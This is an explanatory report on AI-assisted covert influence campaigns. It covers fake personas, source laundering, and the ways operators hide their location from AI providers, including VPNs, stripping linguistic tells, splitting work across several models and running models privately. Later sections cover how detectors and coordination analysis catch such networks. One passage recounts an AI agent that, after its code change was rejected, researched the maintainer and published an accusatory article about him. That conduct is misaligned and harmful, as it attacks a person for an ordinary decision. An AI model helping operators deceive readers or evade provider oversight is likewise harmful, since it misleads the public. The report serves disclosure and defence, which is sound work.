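But the threshold probably does not transfer directly. The players had no reason to prefer one name over another, and they lost money whenever they failed to match. A resident who hates the bypass has a reason to keep opposing it and would lose at most some goodwill by disagreeing with Martin. The finding applies better to arbitrary conventions, such as which hashtag people use or what they call the other side, than to firm political views.

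An operator also has to decide which users to target. In *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (2024), Truong, Lou and colleagues modelled a social network in which simulated users see and reshare posts from the accounts they follow. They added fake accounts that spread low-quality content and compared several tactics. Infiltration, or getting real users to follow the fake accounts, was the most likely to make that content go viral. Flooding the network with appealing posts increased the damage, while targeting particular users, such as influential ones, reduced it.

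The last result does not contradict the finding by Passaro and colleagues that a small minority could overturn a convention if it held the best-connected positions. In their simulation the committed agents were themselves the well-connected members, whereas Truong and colleagues' fake accounts were trying to get the attention of well-connected users. A new persona can try to get that attention on its first day, but it has to build a large following to become well connected itself.

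Both studies used simulated users who follow simple rules, so their results are better evidence of how posts spread through a network than of what people believe after reading them.

### "Mother" and "child" accounts

The people running the commercial operation in Israel that used an AI company's model to write comments called this method "Mother-Child", according to Meta.

The mothers were presumably the network's main accounts, which posed as local news sources, religious organisations, political activists and civic groups. The children were clusters of cruder automated accounts. Their AI-written comments raised engagement on the main accounts' posts, which helped those posts reach more people.

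Meta removed a network of 215 Facebook accounts, four Facebook pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts that probably worked for several clients. It targeted the United States, Britain, France, Australia, Iran, Angola, Gabon and Togo. The network attacked immigrants and Muslims in France, Britain and Australia, and criticised the governments of Iran and Angola. During New York's mayoral campaign, a small cluster of its automated accounts posted in local Facebook groups and commented directly.

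About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts, and about 32,500 followed at least one of its pages. The operators spent only around $100 on adverts. The network from France and Spain that used freelancers spent about $21,400, and its pages had about 184,200 followers. Fake engagement may have taken the place of most of the paid advertising the first network would otherwise have needed.

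However, followers can be fake, just as comments can. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, found that a page impersonating a child-protection charity had 1,900 followers, who themselves showed signs of being inauthentic. Meta does not report how many of the 248,000 were real people or whether any of them changed their views.

The charity page belonged to a campaign against the left-wing party La France Insoumise and three of its candidates in the French municipal elections of March 2026. VIGINUM's June report on the campaign describes in detail how fake accounts supported one another. On the day one page published its first post, 500 other Facebook pages liked it. Many had no followers and described themselves as beauty pages. One night, at least 21 fake accounts posted the same link under a candidate's video between 00:01 and 00:02.

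When a new website attacked the same candidate, another page welcomed it with the words "We are not alone" and added that many people seemed to share the page's concerns. VIGINUM considers the page and the website part of the same operation, which would mean that the operators created both critics and presented them as unconnected.

They also staged a disagreement. One website posed as a voting guide for Muslims and listed the party's candidates as sympathetic to religious law. A second site, in the name of a radical Islamist group that no longer exists, praised the guide, while an invented Catholic association denounced it. Both sides treated the guide as real, so even a reader who disliked both could easily have believed that it was.

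VIGINUM found that the campaign's visibility stayed low before the elections, despite many attempts at artificial amplification, such as the five hundred likes from empty beauty pages. Agents with local names, histories and opinions would make more plausible supporters than such pages, but fake engagement often fails to attract real attention, as it did in the French case.

VIGINUM identified the Israeli company BlackCore as the probable source of the campaign. In Reuters' *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* (2026), the agency's chief says the same methods appear to have been used in Angola, Togo, Scotland and New York, and that it was unclear who commissioned the work in France. The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) adds that the company's training for government employees in Angola included launching a supervised influence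 operation. Meta does not name the firm behind the network it removed. The two sets of targets overlap in France, Angola, Togo and New York, which suggests but does not prove that BlackCore ran both operations.

### Do people discount strangers?

Most people know that online comments can be fake, and they have little reason to care what an unknown baker thinks about a road. If readers give strangers' opinions almost no weight, comments from two hundred invented strangers should not sway them much.

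There is some support for this, since the voters on the news site did not copy every signal they saw. They resisted false downvotes, and their reactions to other people's votes depended on whether those people were friends or enemies.

But a large number of strangers can still persuade someone who gives each of them little weight. Suppose an undecided resident assumes that each commenter is right only 50.5% of the time. Each comment in favour of the bypass then multiplies the odds that it is a good idea by 0.505 / 0.495, or about 1.02. After 200 such comments, the odds are about 55 to 1, and the resident is 98% sure. If the comments all come from one source, the resident should count them together as one voice at most, rather than discount each one separately.

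The calculation shows that readers can be sensibly sceptical of each account and still be badly misled by the crowd. It does not predict how far opinion in Port Ellery would shift, because few people add up evidence so mechanically, and the two-hundredth comment surely moves a reader less than the second.

An agent that keeps the same persona can also become familiar to people, spending months asking about tide times and congratulating them on their grandchildren before it mentions the bypass. On r/ChangeMyView, users conceded arguments even to invented strangers, although they had gone there to have their views challenged. Once a real neighbour repeats Martin's argument, other people hear it from someone they know.

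The agents' likes may change what the ranking system shows even to a resident who ignores every unfamiliar account. That resident would then see more posts about the bypass, including posts by real supporters whom the agents have promoted, and fewer about the harbour noise study.

The objection is a good reason to expect small effects, especially from new accounts with no history, but a weak reason to expect no effect. Each experiment tests only one part of the process: votes on a news site, conversations with agents, names for a face, or reposts in a simulation. None of them measures how far a hidden swarm would move opinion in a real community.

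Discounting strangers is also unfair to the real people among them. A new resident who knows nobody in Port Ellery and opposes the bypass for good reasons would look much like one of the agents to a suspicious reader. Martin, after six months in the harbour group, might seem more trustworthy than the new resident.

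## How authorship, operator and sponsor are concealed

A suspicious neighbour struggles to tell Martin from the new resident because she sees only a name, a photograph and some posts for each. Facebook, the construction firm's bank and the company that hosts Martin's model each hold other evidence. An operator who wants to stay hidden has to deceive several of these parties at once, and needs a different kind of concealment for each.

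| Layer | What it hides | From whom | Who may still find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine authorship | That a model wrote or edited the text | Readers, editors, moderators | The company that hosts the model |
| Persona | That the author does not exist | Readers, editors, moderators | Anyone who checks the biography |
| Links between accounts | That many voices have one operator | Readers, platforms | A platform or web host that compares the accounts |
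| Location and access | Where the operator works | AI companies, platforms | The same companies, if the operator is careless |
| Sponsor | Who pays or benefits | Everyone, sometimes including the staff | Banks, the hired firm, insiders |

Operators often hide that a machine wrote their text, even though this reveals less than the identity of the operator or sponsor would, since many honest people use chatbots to tidy their letters. According to Anthropic, the Russian-speaking operator in Bangui pushed Claude to drop its usual formatting habits so that Radio Lengo Songo's news would not read like AI text. An American news site called The Wire by Acutus put fake bylines on articles from an automated pipeline, which also sent bots to ask real people for quotes. Tom's Hardware reports that the site's publicly readable code exposed the whole production system, and describes the site as linked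 to an OpenAI super PAC (a type of political fund).

A persona only has to pass the checks its audience makes. Martin's neighbours might ask which ferry he worked on, and an editor might ask for a short biography and some earlier articles. Hiding the links between accounts is harder, because a single detail in common can connect them, as LKM's shared hosting did. Anthropic found operators removing metadata and codenames from their files before delivering them.

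Anthropic blocks access from Iran, and OpenAI does not allow it from Russia, so operators in those countries have to hide their location from the AI company. They commonly use a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through a server elsewhere so that websites receive the server's address instead of the user's. Others have used foreign phone numbers, switched between accounts, or reached Claude through third-party services that masked their addresses.

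Operators who use a VPN can still reveal who they are through what they type. If someone connects through the Netherlands but writes in Persian, names an employer and asks for help with a report to a superior, the AI company learns more from those messages than the VPN hid.

### Passing a claim through other people's hands

Source laundering hides where a claim comes from. The operator passes the claim through fake or unwitting outlets until it seems to come from an independent source.

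If the construction firm itself said that the bypass would cut ten minutes from the drive to the hospital, residents would treat the claim as advertising. The consultant therefore invents a "Harbour Policy Forum", which publishes the figure in a report. An invented transport writer cites the report in an opinion column, and the county newspaper prints it. The firm can now quote the newspaper. To find the source of the figure, a resident has to trace it through the newspaper, the columnist and the Forum before reaching the firm.

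The newspaper is the most valuable link because it is real and already has readers who trust it. Its staff do not need to know anything about the campaign.

Operators were placing articles under invented bylines long before they had chatbots. Citizen Lab found that personas in an Iran-linked network called Endless Mayfly had published articles under their own bylines on other people's websites. Code for Africa found that 27 websites in Africa had published articles by an invented author called Godsin. One of them belonged to Vanguard, a Nigerian media group, which also carried Code for Africa's investigation on its website. Vanguard had published another fictitious author, João Fabunmi, as well, and took down the articles after the investigators contacted it.

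### Bogus Bylines: seven journalists who did not exist

An Iranian operation used the same method with help from ChatGPT. OpenAI named it Bogus Bylines and described it in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). The operators invented seven Western journalists, among them Ervin B. Hoskins, Michael Harrison, Ericka Feusier and Noah Lamington. They had ChatGPT improve long articles and write the cover letters, then pitched the articles to small and medium-sized outlets.

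OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. Output rose after the war between the United States and Iran began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

OpenAI did not name the outlets, but anyone could search for the bylines. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) lists a small Florida newspaper, Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor among the outlets that ran articles by "Hoskins". The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes* (2026) adds that "Lamington" appeared in International Policy Digest and "Feusier" in Eurasia Review and Common Dreams.

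The operation depended mainly on its personas. An editor might still publish a freelance writer's article after learning that AI had polished it, but would be very unlikely to publish it after learning that the writer did not exist. The operators also used VPNs to hide their location from OpenAI.

Several clues exposed the operators. They wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Persian. Most of the invented journalists' biographies placed them in the United States, but someone in Iran or elsewhere in West Asia was running their social media accounts. The operators also used the name "Michael Harrison", which had already appeared in an Iranian campaign that Meta stopped in March, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026).

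The articles had a far larger potential audience than the operation's own posts. One outlet had nearly two million followers on Facebook, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram. The number of people who read the planted articles is unknown. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four on the Breakout Scale.

It rated the operation's comments only Category Two. The accounts posted them in batches, often minutes apart, including more than two dozen series of hostile replies in Persian to Iran International, a television channel based in Britain. Most comments got a few likes at best, and many of those came from the operation's own accounts. The low engagement was hidden in the operators' internal reports because they counted views of the posts they had commented on, so an unread comment under a video with a million views would count as a million views.

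OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August 2026, two months before the latest article appeared. Perhaps an editor was slow to publish it, or the operators carried on without ChatGPT.

### The Burke Institute: borrowed scholars

Operators can invent an institute and use its apparent authority to support many different claims. OpenAI discovered the operation around the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel, while investigating AI-generated social media posts. The posts linked to the institute's website, which published a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably, along with reports attacking France, Germany and the European Union.

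According to OpenAI, the operators used VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They posted from accounts in the institute's name and from others that appeared to belong to ordinary users. The website published the index alongside genuine scholarly articles copied from elsewhere, so that the index looked like the work of a serious institution.

The website carelessly attributed a copied article on migration to Kate Howell, supposedly an expert at the Migration Policy Institute. Howell is a professor of food chemistry in Australia. One of the article's three authors was called Kate Hooper, so someone may have confused the names. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the website also listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard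 of the Burke Institute. Meta found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting platforms.

The most revealing slip was the phrase "the Svetofor coalition" in an article about Germany. Germans called their coalition of socialists, liberals and greens the *Ampelkoalition*, or traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the article was probably machine-translated from one of them. OpenAI's models had not written the article. The operators had asked ChatGPT to hide their origins in the posts, but the website the posts advertised still contained clues.

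The posts typically got few views. The operators also created logos for a dozen Telegram channels, some of which promoted the institute, and these generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

It is less clear who the institute belongs to. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia. The institute's published rebuttal has no named author, and Brandt notes that it did not address a denial by UNICEF, which the website lists as a partner. These omissions are suspicious, but they do not establish who founded or paid for the institute.

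### Dark Clark: real researchers and an invented manager

Dark Clark, the Russian operation in OpenAI's October report, also had a research organisation, but its research was real. The organisation, called the Social Research Center, described itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The operators posed as an invented manager called Mia Clark to hire, pay and direct local researchers. OpenAI believes that the researchers worked in good faith and did not know their employers were in Russia.

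OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre, many with original research (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). This gave the centre better cover than the Burke Institute had. Only the manager was fake, so a reporter who rang one of the centre's researchers would have reached a real person who had written the article and could discuss it.

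The operators also posed as education authorities in Lima, Peru, and emailed schools telling them to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Russian propaganda has long used to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. According to the operators' own reports, some schools complied and sent photographs. The operators then got stories into Peruvian and Polish media that accused Ukraine of spreading extremism in Latin America.

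An ordinary laundering chain gives a false or slanted claim a respectable source. Here, if the reports are accurate, the operators first created the event. A journalist who checked the story would have found a real school and real photographs, but not the Russian origin of the email that prompted them.

OpenAI confirmed that the articles appeared and that one drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The accounts of the school events are less certain, because the operators wrote them for their superiors and sometimes exaggerated their successes or took credit for other people's work.

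The reports also exposed the operation, because the operators used ChatGPT to translate, edit and write them, mainly in Russian. This let OpenAI read accounts of activities that had little to do with AI. The operators also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Wagner, the Russian mercenary group founded by the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, and about Politology, an organisation that reportedly took over some of Prigozhin's influence work. Leaked documents suggest that Russia's foreign intelligence service now runs Politology.

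Dark Clark's operators claimed credit for activities that others had already linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. These claims are not reliable evidence of a connection, because the operators also took credit for things they had not done and may have been claiming Politology's work too. OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a specific organisation.

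The operation also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the first time it had reported disrupting an operation at that level. It judged that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made parts of the work easier.

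### Iranian state bodies as "the director"

Readers discount what governments publish through their own newspapers and broadcasters. Staff at three Iranian state-aligned institutions used Claude for campaign plans and persona systems, and to make official messages look like independent opinion. One of the institutions, the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, works through cultural attachés abroad, and an operator there described their role as "not to be the narrator, but the director".

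A second institution, the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. Its leaders also ran a content factory called Manjanegh, or Catapult. Dozens of activists repackaged public reports by Iran's security services under personas with no visible connection to those services. Paid campaigns then spread the material through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. A reader who followed several channels could have seen the same official report several times, each time presented as a different person's opinion.

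The third, the Bina Cultural Observatory, relied on the authority of foreign sources. During the 2026 war, it attributed false claims to the American research institutions CSIS, Brookings and RAND. It also presented other material as the work of foreign writers. Some of its hashtag campaigns looked as though ordinary citizens had started them, which combined source laundering with synthetic consensus.

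The operators used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide from Anthropic, but then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. Some of their documents had the institution's branding in the footer. Anthropic checked these details against public sources and rated the activity Category Three. It saw the content on several platforms, including channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards on the Iranian messaging service Eitaa.

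### How one Russian story became several

The four state-media operations that Anthropic disrupted were covert in how they handled claims before and after publication. Writing for Sputnik or RT is not in itself covert, because both are openly Russian outlets.

A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and opposition posts into articles in Russian. Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the Russian news agency RIA Novosti published the articles, and a network of Russian and Moldovan outlets repeated them, so each outlet seemed to confirm the others. The same person spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

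In a Russian state-media operation, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, but the operator told it to remove those caveats and present everything as confirmed. Readers could then no longer tell from the wording that a claim was uncertain, and because it appeared in multiple outlets, they could not easily see that it came from a single source.

A contractor used Claude to write Spanish articles for Sputnik's Latin American audience. The contractor also supplied content to a supposedly independent Telegram channel that presented Kremlin-aligned stories as local commentary. A Sputnik presenter and producer supervised this work. An employee of a Russian state-owned outlet used Claude to write headlines, captions and voiceover scripts based on material from Russian newswires, the foreign intelligence service and the Defence Ministry.

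Commercial operators, as well as state employees, can conceal an article's source. The commercial platform in Malaysia republished articles from Xinhua, CGTN, Sputnik and TV BRICS on Malaysia Pulse, removed the references to those foreign outlets and presented the articles as independent Malaysian reporting.

Anthropic's detection systems flagged the Russian staff's accounts, and investigators then searched for the text that Claude had produced. A post on Sputnik Africa's X account matched it exactly. Anthropic does not describe a single mistake that exposed the staff, but copying the output word for word was careless because it connected a private session to a public post.

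These operators did not need to build an audience because state media already had one. Anthropic confirmed that some of the material aired, but it could not tell how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude.

### What a client gets from a hired firm

In influence-for-hire, the hired firm opens the accounts, registers the websites and writes the prompts, so all the traces that an AI company or a platform can collect lead to that firm. The client appears only in a contract, a payment or a conversation, which the AI company and the platform don't normally see.

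The content may not reveal the client either. A firm with several clients can publish opposing views, and one with ordinary customers can mix covert work with legitimate advertising. OpenAI (2025) found a Russian operation that promoted a news brand called Newstop Africa and also made advertisements for Russian companies and unlicensed online gambling. OpenAI considered this mix consistent with a marketing business that sold covert influence alongside its regular services.

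A client can deny knowing what it bought even if its payment comes to light. If an inquiry in Port Ellery found the construction firm's invoice for "resident engagement", the firm could say it had hired a consultant to talk to residents and had assumed the residents were real. To disprove this, the inquiry would need evidence of what the firm knew, such as an email asking for two hundred personas or a weekly report on their performance.

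A client cannot see covert work directly, so the firm has to document it in reports to get paid. These reports are a weakness of the arrangement, because staff can leak them or an AI company can read them. If the firm is exposed, all its clients may be too. But a client is still better protected than if its own employees ran the accounts.

Hiring a firm also makes it harder to assign responsibility to a government. Bogus Bylines originated in Iran, but OpenAI could not say who was behind it and thought it resembled the work of paid influence firms. This evidence does not establish that "Iran" invented the journalists, as headlines claimed. The customer may well have been part of the Iranian state, but prompts written in Persian do not show who paid for the operation.

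### Losing the AI company as a witness

Much of what is known about these cases comes from the companies whose models the operators used. OpenAI could read Dark Clark's reports to superiors, and Anthropic could read the job titles of the Iranian staff. These companies can also see a campaign before the public does, because operators use the models to plan it, choose targets and draft the first posts.

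An operator who runs an open-weight model on private hardware sends none of this to the developer. The developer has no account to ban and no session to compare with a published post. The operator no longer needs a VPN to reach the model, and can name the sponsor in the memory file without an AI company reading it.

Renting a server is less private than owning one, since the server's owner has payment and login records. Using several companies' models at once leaves each company with only part of the evidence. In 2024, for example, OpenAI disrupted an operation it called A2Z. The company acknowledged that it learned the same people were behind another operation only because Anthropic had published a detailed report on that one.

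Running a model privately prevents an AI provider from observing the operators, and the provider often has the clearest view of their intentions. It does not hide their activity on the platforms. Posts still come from accounts with logins, websites still need hosting, and people still have to be paid. US officials and security researchers still learned of the agents that Iran, China and groups in Israel built on Chinese open-weight models.

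The published record is skewed because Anthropic and OpenAI can report only on operators they caught using their models. The cases probably overrepresent operators who described their plans to an American company, relative to those who kept everything on their own machines. Anthropic's finding that most of the operations it saw reached few real people may not hold for operations it could not see.

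### An agent whose owner stayed unknown

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires human involvement in contributions. The agent looked into Shambaugh's past work and published an article accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh described the episode on his blog, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

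This case differs from the others in almost every layer. The agent did not hide that it was an AI, it had no network of false supporters, and nobody has identified a sponsor. Anyone could read the article and see which account had published it, but not who had set up the agent or whether that person had wanted the attack.

The owner later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and called the agent a social experiment to test whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a freely available program for running agents, in an isolated environment with its own accounts. The owner had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

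The owner denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the article before it appeared. The agent's personality file, which the owner shared, included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down, but none to attack anyone. If this account is accurate, the owner created a combative character, gave it a way to publish and left it largely unsupervised, and the agent chose the target and wrote the accusations.

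The article appeared during more than two days of almost continuous activity by the agent, and no person could have directed every step for that long without sleep. Shambaugh concluded that the agent had most likely acted by itself. But the owner could still have ordered the attack with a single instruction at the right moment. The evidence about the owner's instructions comes from the owner, who remains anonymous and would have good reason to deny ordering the attack even if they had.

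## How coordinated accounts are detected and traced

Shambaugh knew from the start that an AI agent had written the article about him, but he still could not find out who owned the agent. A moderator of Port Ellery's harbour group would not even know at the start which of the few hundred posts about the bypass were by agents and which were by residents.

### Why single posts give so little away

The obvious first step is to run each post through a detector, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Detectors look for statistical patterns, such as a model's tendency to choose predictable words, which are easier to detect in long texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays written before ChatGPT's release, so any AI label was an error. Both rarely labelled an essay as AI-written, but GPTZero's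 error rate rose about tenfold when the count also included "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts.

To test detectors on short posts, such as one-sentence comments, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had two open-weight models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. Each model received a description of the user and the discussion so far, then wrote a reply about as long as the user's own.

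The team scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random AI post as more suspicious than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Existing detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.70. The team then trained new detectors on its imitations and tested them on posts by real Twitter bots, whose own messages had revealed that they were bots.

| Detector | One imitated post | One post by a real bot | All posts by a real bot |
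|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OSM-Det | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| New detector (mBERT version) | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The last column shows the benefit of averaging a detector's scores across an account's posts. A person may write one sentence that looks machine-made, but is unlikely to write twenty. If a detector with an AUC of 0.72 made independent errors on each post, averaging its scores over 20 posts would raise the AUC above 0.99. Trokhymovych and colleagues measured only about 0.97, presumably because an account's posts share a style and the detector repeats its mistakes. They also warn that newer bots may be much harder to catch than the ones they tested.

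Operators can make detection harder by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of the style they want. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, fine-tuned four models on ordinary tweets for between 3 cents and $26 each. The detector GPTZero correctly classified 94.5% of tweets as human or AI when the AI tweets came from the standard GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the model reduced that to 49.4%, no better than guessing. A detector trained on the fine-tuned model's output reached 72%, but an investigator would not normally have that output. Human readers' accuracy fell from 61% to 54%. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports even lower human accuracy, 50% to 52%.

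Even a perfect detector could not tell Martin from a real neighbour who had a chatbot tidy her letter.

### Looking for unlikely coincidences

Investigators get further by comparing accounts with each other. Two strangers may well share the same article, but they are unlikely to share the same ten obscure ones. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, turned this into a general method:

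1. Choose a suspicion, for example that a group of accounts is promoting the same websites.
2. Record the traces that would reveal it, such as links, phrases, images or posting times. Leave out accounts with too little activity to judge.
3. Connect each account to its traces, giving less weight to popular ones.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Keep only the improbably strong ties between accounts.
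6. Extract the clusters, meaning groups of accounts that are still connected, directly or through one another.
7. Read what the accounts in each cluster have posted.

Suppose five accounts in Port Ellery each shared five articles last week. All five shared the council's noise study, which half the town was reading, so the investigator ignores it. The letters stand for the other articles.

| Account | Articles shared |
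|---|---|
| Martin | A, B, C, D |
| School secretary | A, B, C, E |
| Baker | B, C, D, F |
| Nurse | D, G, H, I |
| Fisherman | G, H, J, K |

One simple measure of similarity, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of articles that both accounts shared by the number that at least one of them shared. Martin and the secretary have three articles in common out of five, so they score 3/5 = 0.60. Five accounts make ten pairs:

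| Pair | In common | In total | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and secretary | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Martin and baker | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Secretary and baker | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Nurse and fisherman | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Martin and nurse | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
| Baker and nurse | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
| The other four pairs | 0 | 8 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, two ties remain, and the accounts of Martin, the secretary and the baker form a cluster. The secretary and the baker are only weakly tied to each other, but both have stronger ties to Martin. If the investigator lowered the cut-off to 0.3 to capture that weak tie, the nurse and the fisherman would form a second cluster, although they are real residents who happen to read the same news site.

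Pacheco and colleagues set strict cut-offs to avoid such mistakes, although this meant missing some coordinated accounts. In a study of tweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, they kept only the strongest 0.5% of ties between accounts. In another, they linked accounts that posted the same images about protests in Hong Kong and kept the strongest 1% of ties. This left 315 accounts in three main clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them.

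In three of its five studies, the team could check how automated the accounts looked. In two of those three, most of the coordinated accounts behaved like people, so a search for bots would have missed them.

### What varied text hides and what it leaves

The method depends on which traces investigators choose, and language models weaken some of the most popular ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured this effect in *TeleTwin* by planting AI-written campaigns among real messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 fake channels, which published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and a few more that pushed an invented claim. Because the researchers planted the campaigns themselves, they knew for certain which channels were fake, which is almost never possible on a real platform.

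| Trace | Campaigns it caught (AUC) | Campaigns it missed or caught less well (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts (1.00) | Reworded posts (0.36–0.53) |
| Shared web address | Posts with a common link (1.00) | Posts without one (no use) |
| Posting at the same moment | Posts within five minutes (0.95–0.97) | Posts spread over six hours (0.42–0.54) |
| Similar words | Reworded posts about a named invention (0.86–0.93) | Campaigns with only five channels (0.63) |
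| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts per channel a day (1.00) | One campaign post per channel a day (0.87–0.94) |

Software compares the meaning of posts by turning each one into a list of numbers. Posts with the same message get similar numbers, even if they are in different languages. Campaigns that mixed English and Russian were as easy to find as those in one language.

The last figure in the table, an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94, means that fake channels usually ranked above real ones. But many of the highest-ranked channels were real ones that relay the same news agencies, so an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake.

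A campaign that wants to look popular has to boost its own posts, even if it varies their wording. Orlando and colleagues simulated a campaign of ten agents, whose re-shares overlapped roughly three times as much as those of ordinary agents. The campaign agents' posts were also more alike. These agents were not told to hide, so a more careful campaign would probably stand out less.

Platforms also have evidence that outsiders can't collect, such as logins, devices and payments. Meta found a Russian network whose pages posed as Hungarian and Ukrainian media. The operators had created some of the pages months in advance, posted legitimate news on them, and then renamed them all at once just before the campaign. Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan that someone had mass-produced, probably to use once they had aged. A text detector couldn't have caught the dormant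 accounts because they had no posts to analyze. Web hosts have similar evidence. For example, shared hosting connected LKM's sites.

Some bots learn by trial and error to avoid detection. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a test platform with 80 such bots and 225 recruited people, 86 of whom took an active part. The software controlling the bots gained points for influencing people and lost points when an automated detector suspended an account.

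Participants reported the accounts they suspected of being bots. The researchers scored these reports from 0 to 1 using F1, a measure that is high only if someone finds most of the bots and makes few false accusations. Men and women both scored about 0.45. Native English speakers scored 0.52 and non-native speakers 0.15, possibly because the native speakers knew more about the American policies under discussion. Combining human reports with AI detectors worked better than using either alone, so people's suspicions can be useful even if they are often wrong.

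### When most flagged accounts are real

A detector can have low error rates and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, 1% of them fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 2% of the real accounts. It would flag 900 fake accounts and 1,980 real ones.

- Of the 1,000 fake accounts, it flags 900.
- Of the 99,000 real accounts, it flags 1,980.

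Altogether it flags 2,880 accounts, and the share that are fake is:

900 / (900 + 1,980) = 31%

More than two thirds of the flagged accounts belong to real people, because real accounts far outnumber fake ones. The table shows how this share changes with the number of fakes and the false alarm rate, assuming the detector catches 90% of fakes in every case.

| Real accounts wrongly flagged | 0.1% of accounts are fake | 1% are fake | 10% are fake |
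|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 31% | 83% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 90% | 99% |

A detector may be good enough to search a group that moderators already suspect, where one account in ten might be fake, but useless for scanning a whole platform.

The false-alarm rate is also hard to know in advance. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its AI-text detectors to a false-alarm rate of 1% on standard test material but found higher rates on real web pages. In the example above, an increase from 1% to 2% would cut the share of correct accusations from 48% to 31%.

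A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If an equally accurate but unrelated test were run on the 2,880 accounts, it would flag 810 of the fakes and about 40 real accounts, so 95% of the flagged accounts would be fake. But two tests that both look for bursts of similar posts would tend to wrongly flag the same real accounts.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted fake campaigns among real Telegram channels. To catch 80% of the quietest campaign, the detector that compared meaning also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels, or up to four real channels for every fake one it caught.

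### Activists who look like a campaign

False alarms are more common for some political communities than for others. In that Telegram test, the detector flagged 30% of channels in a group the researchers called "alternative geopolitics" and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and other Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared words, wrongly flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the war of June 2025, though that figure is rough because there were only eight of them. A platform that removed accounts on this evidence would silence some communities far more than others, and which ones would depend on the detector it used.

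Activists are especially likely to be flagged because they really do coordinate. The largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day before the 2018 American midterm elections had 404 accounts. They had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts were coordinated, but the method could not determine whether the people behind them genuinely supported gun control. The researchers say that coordination does not prove bad intent.

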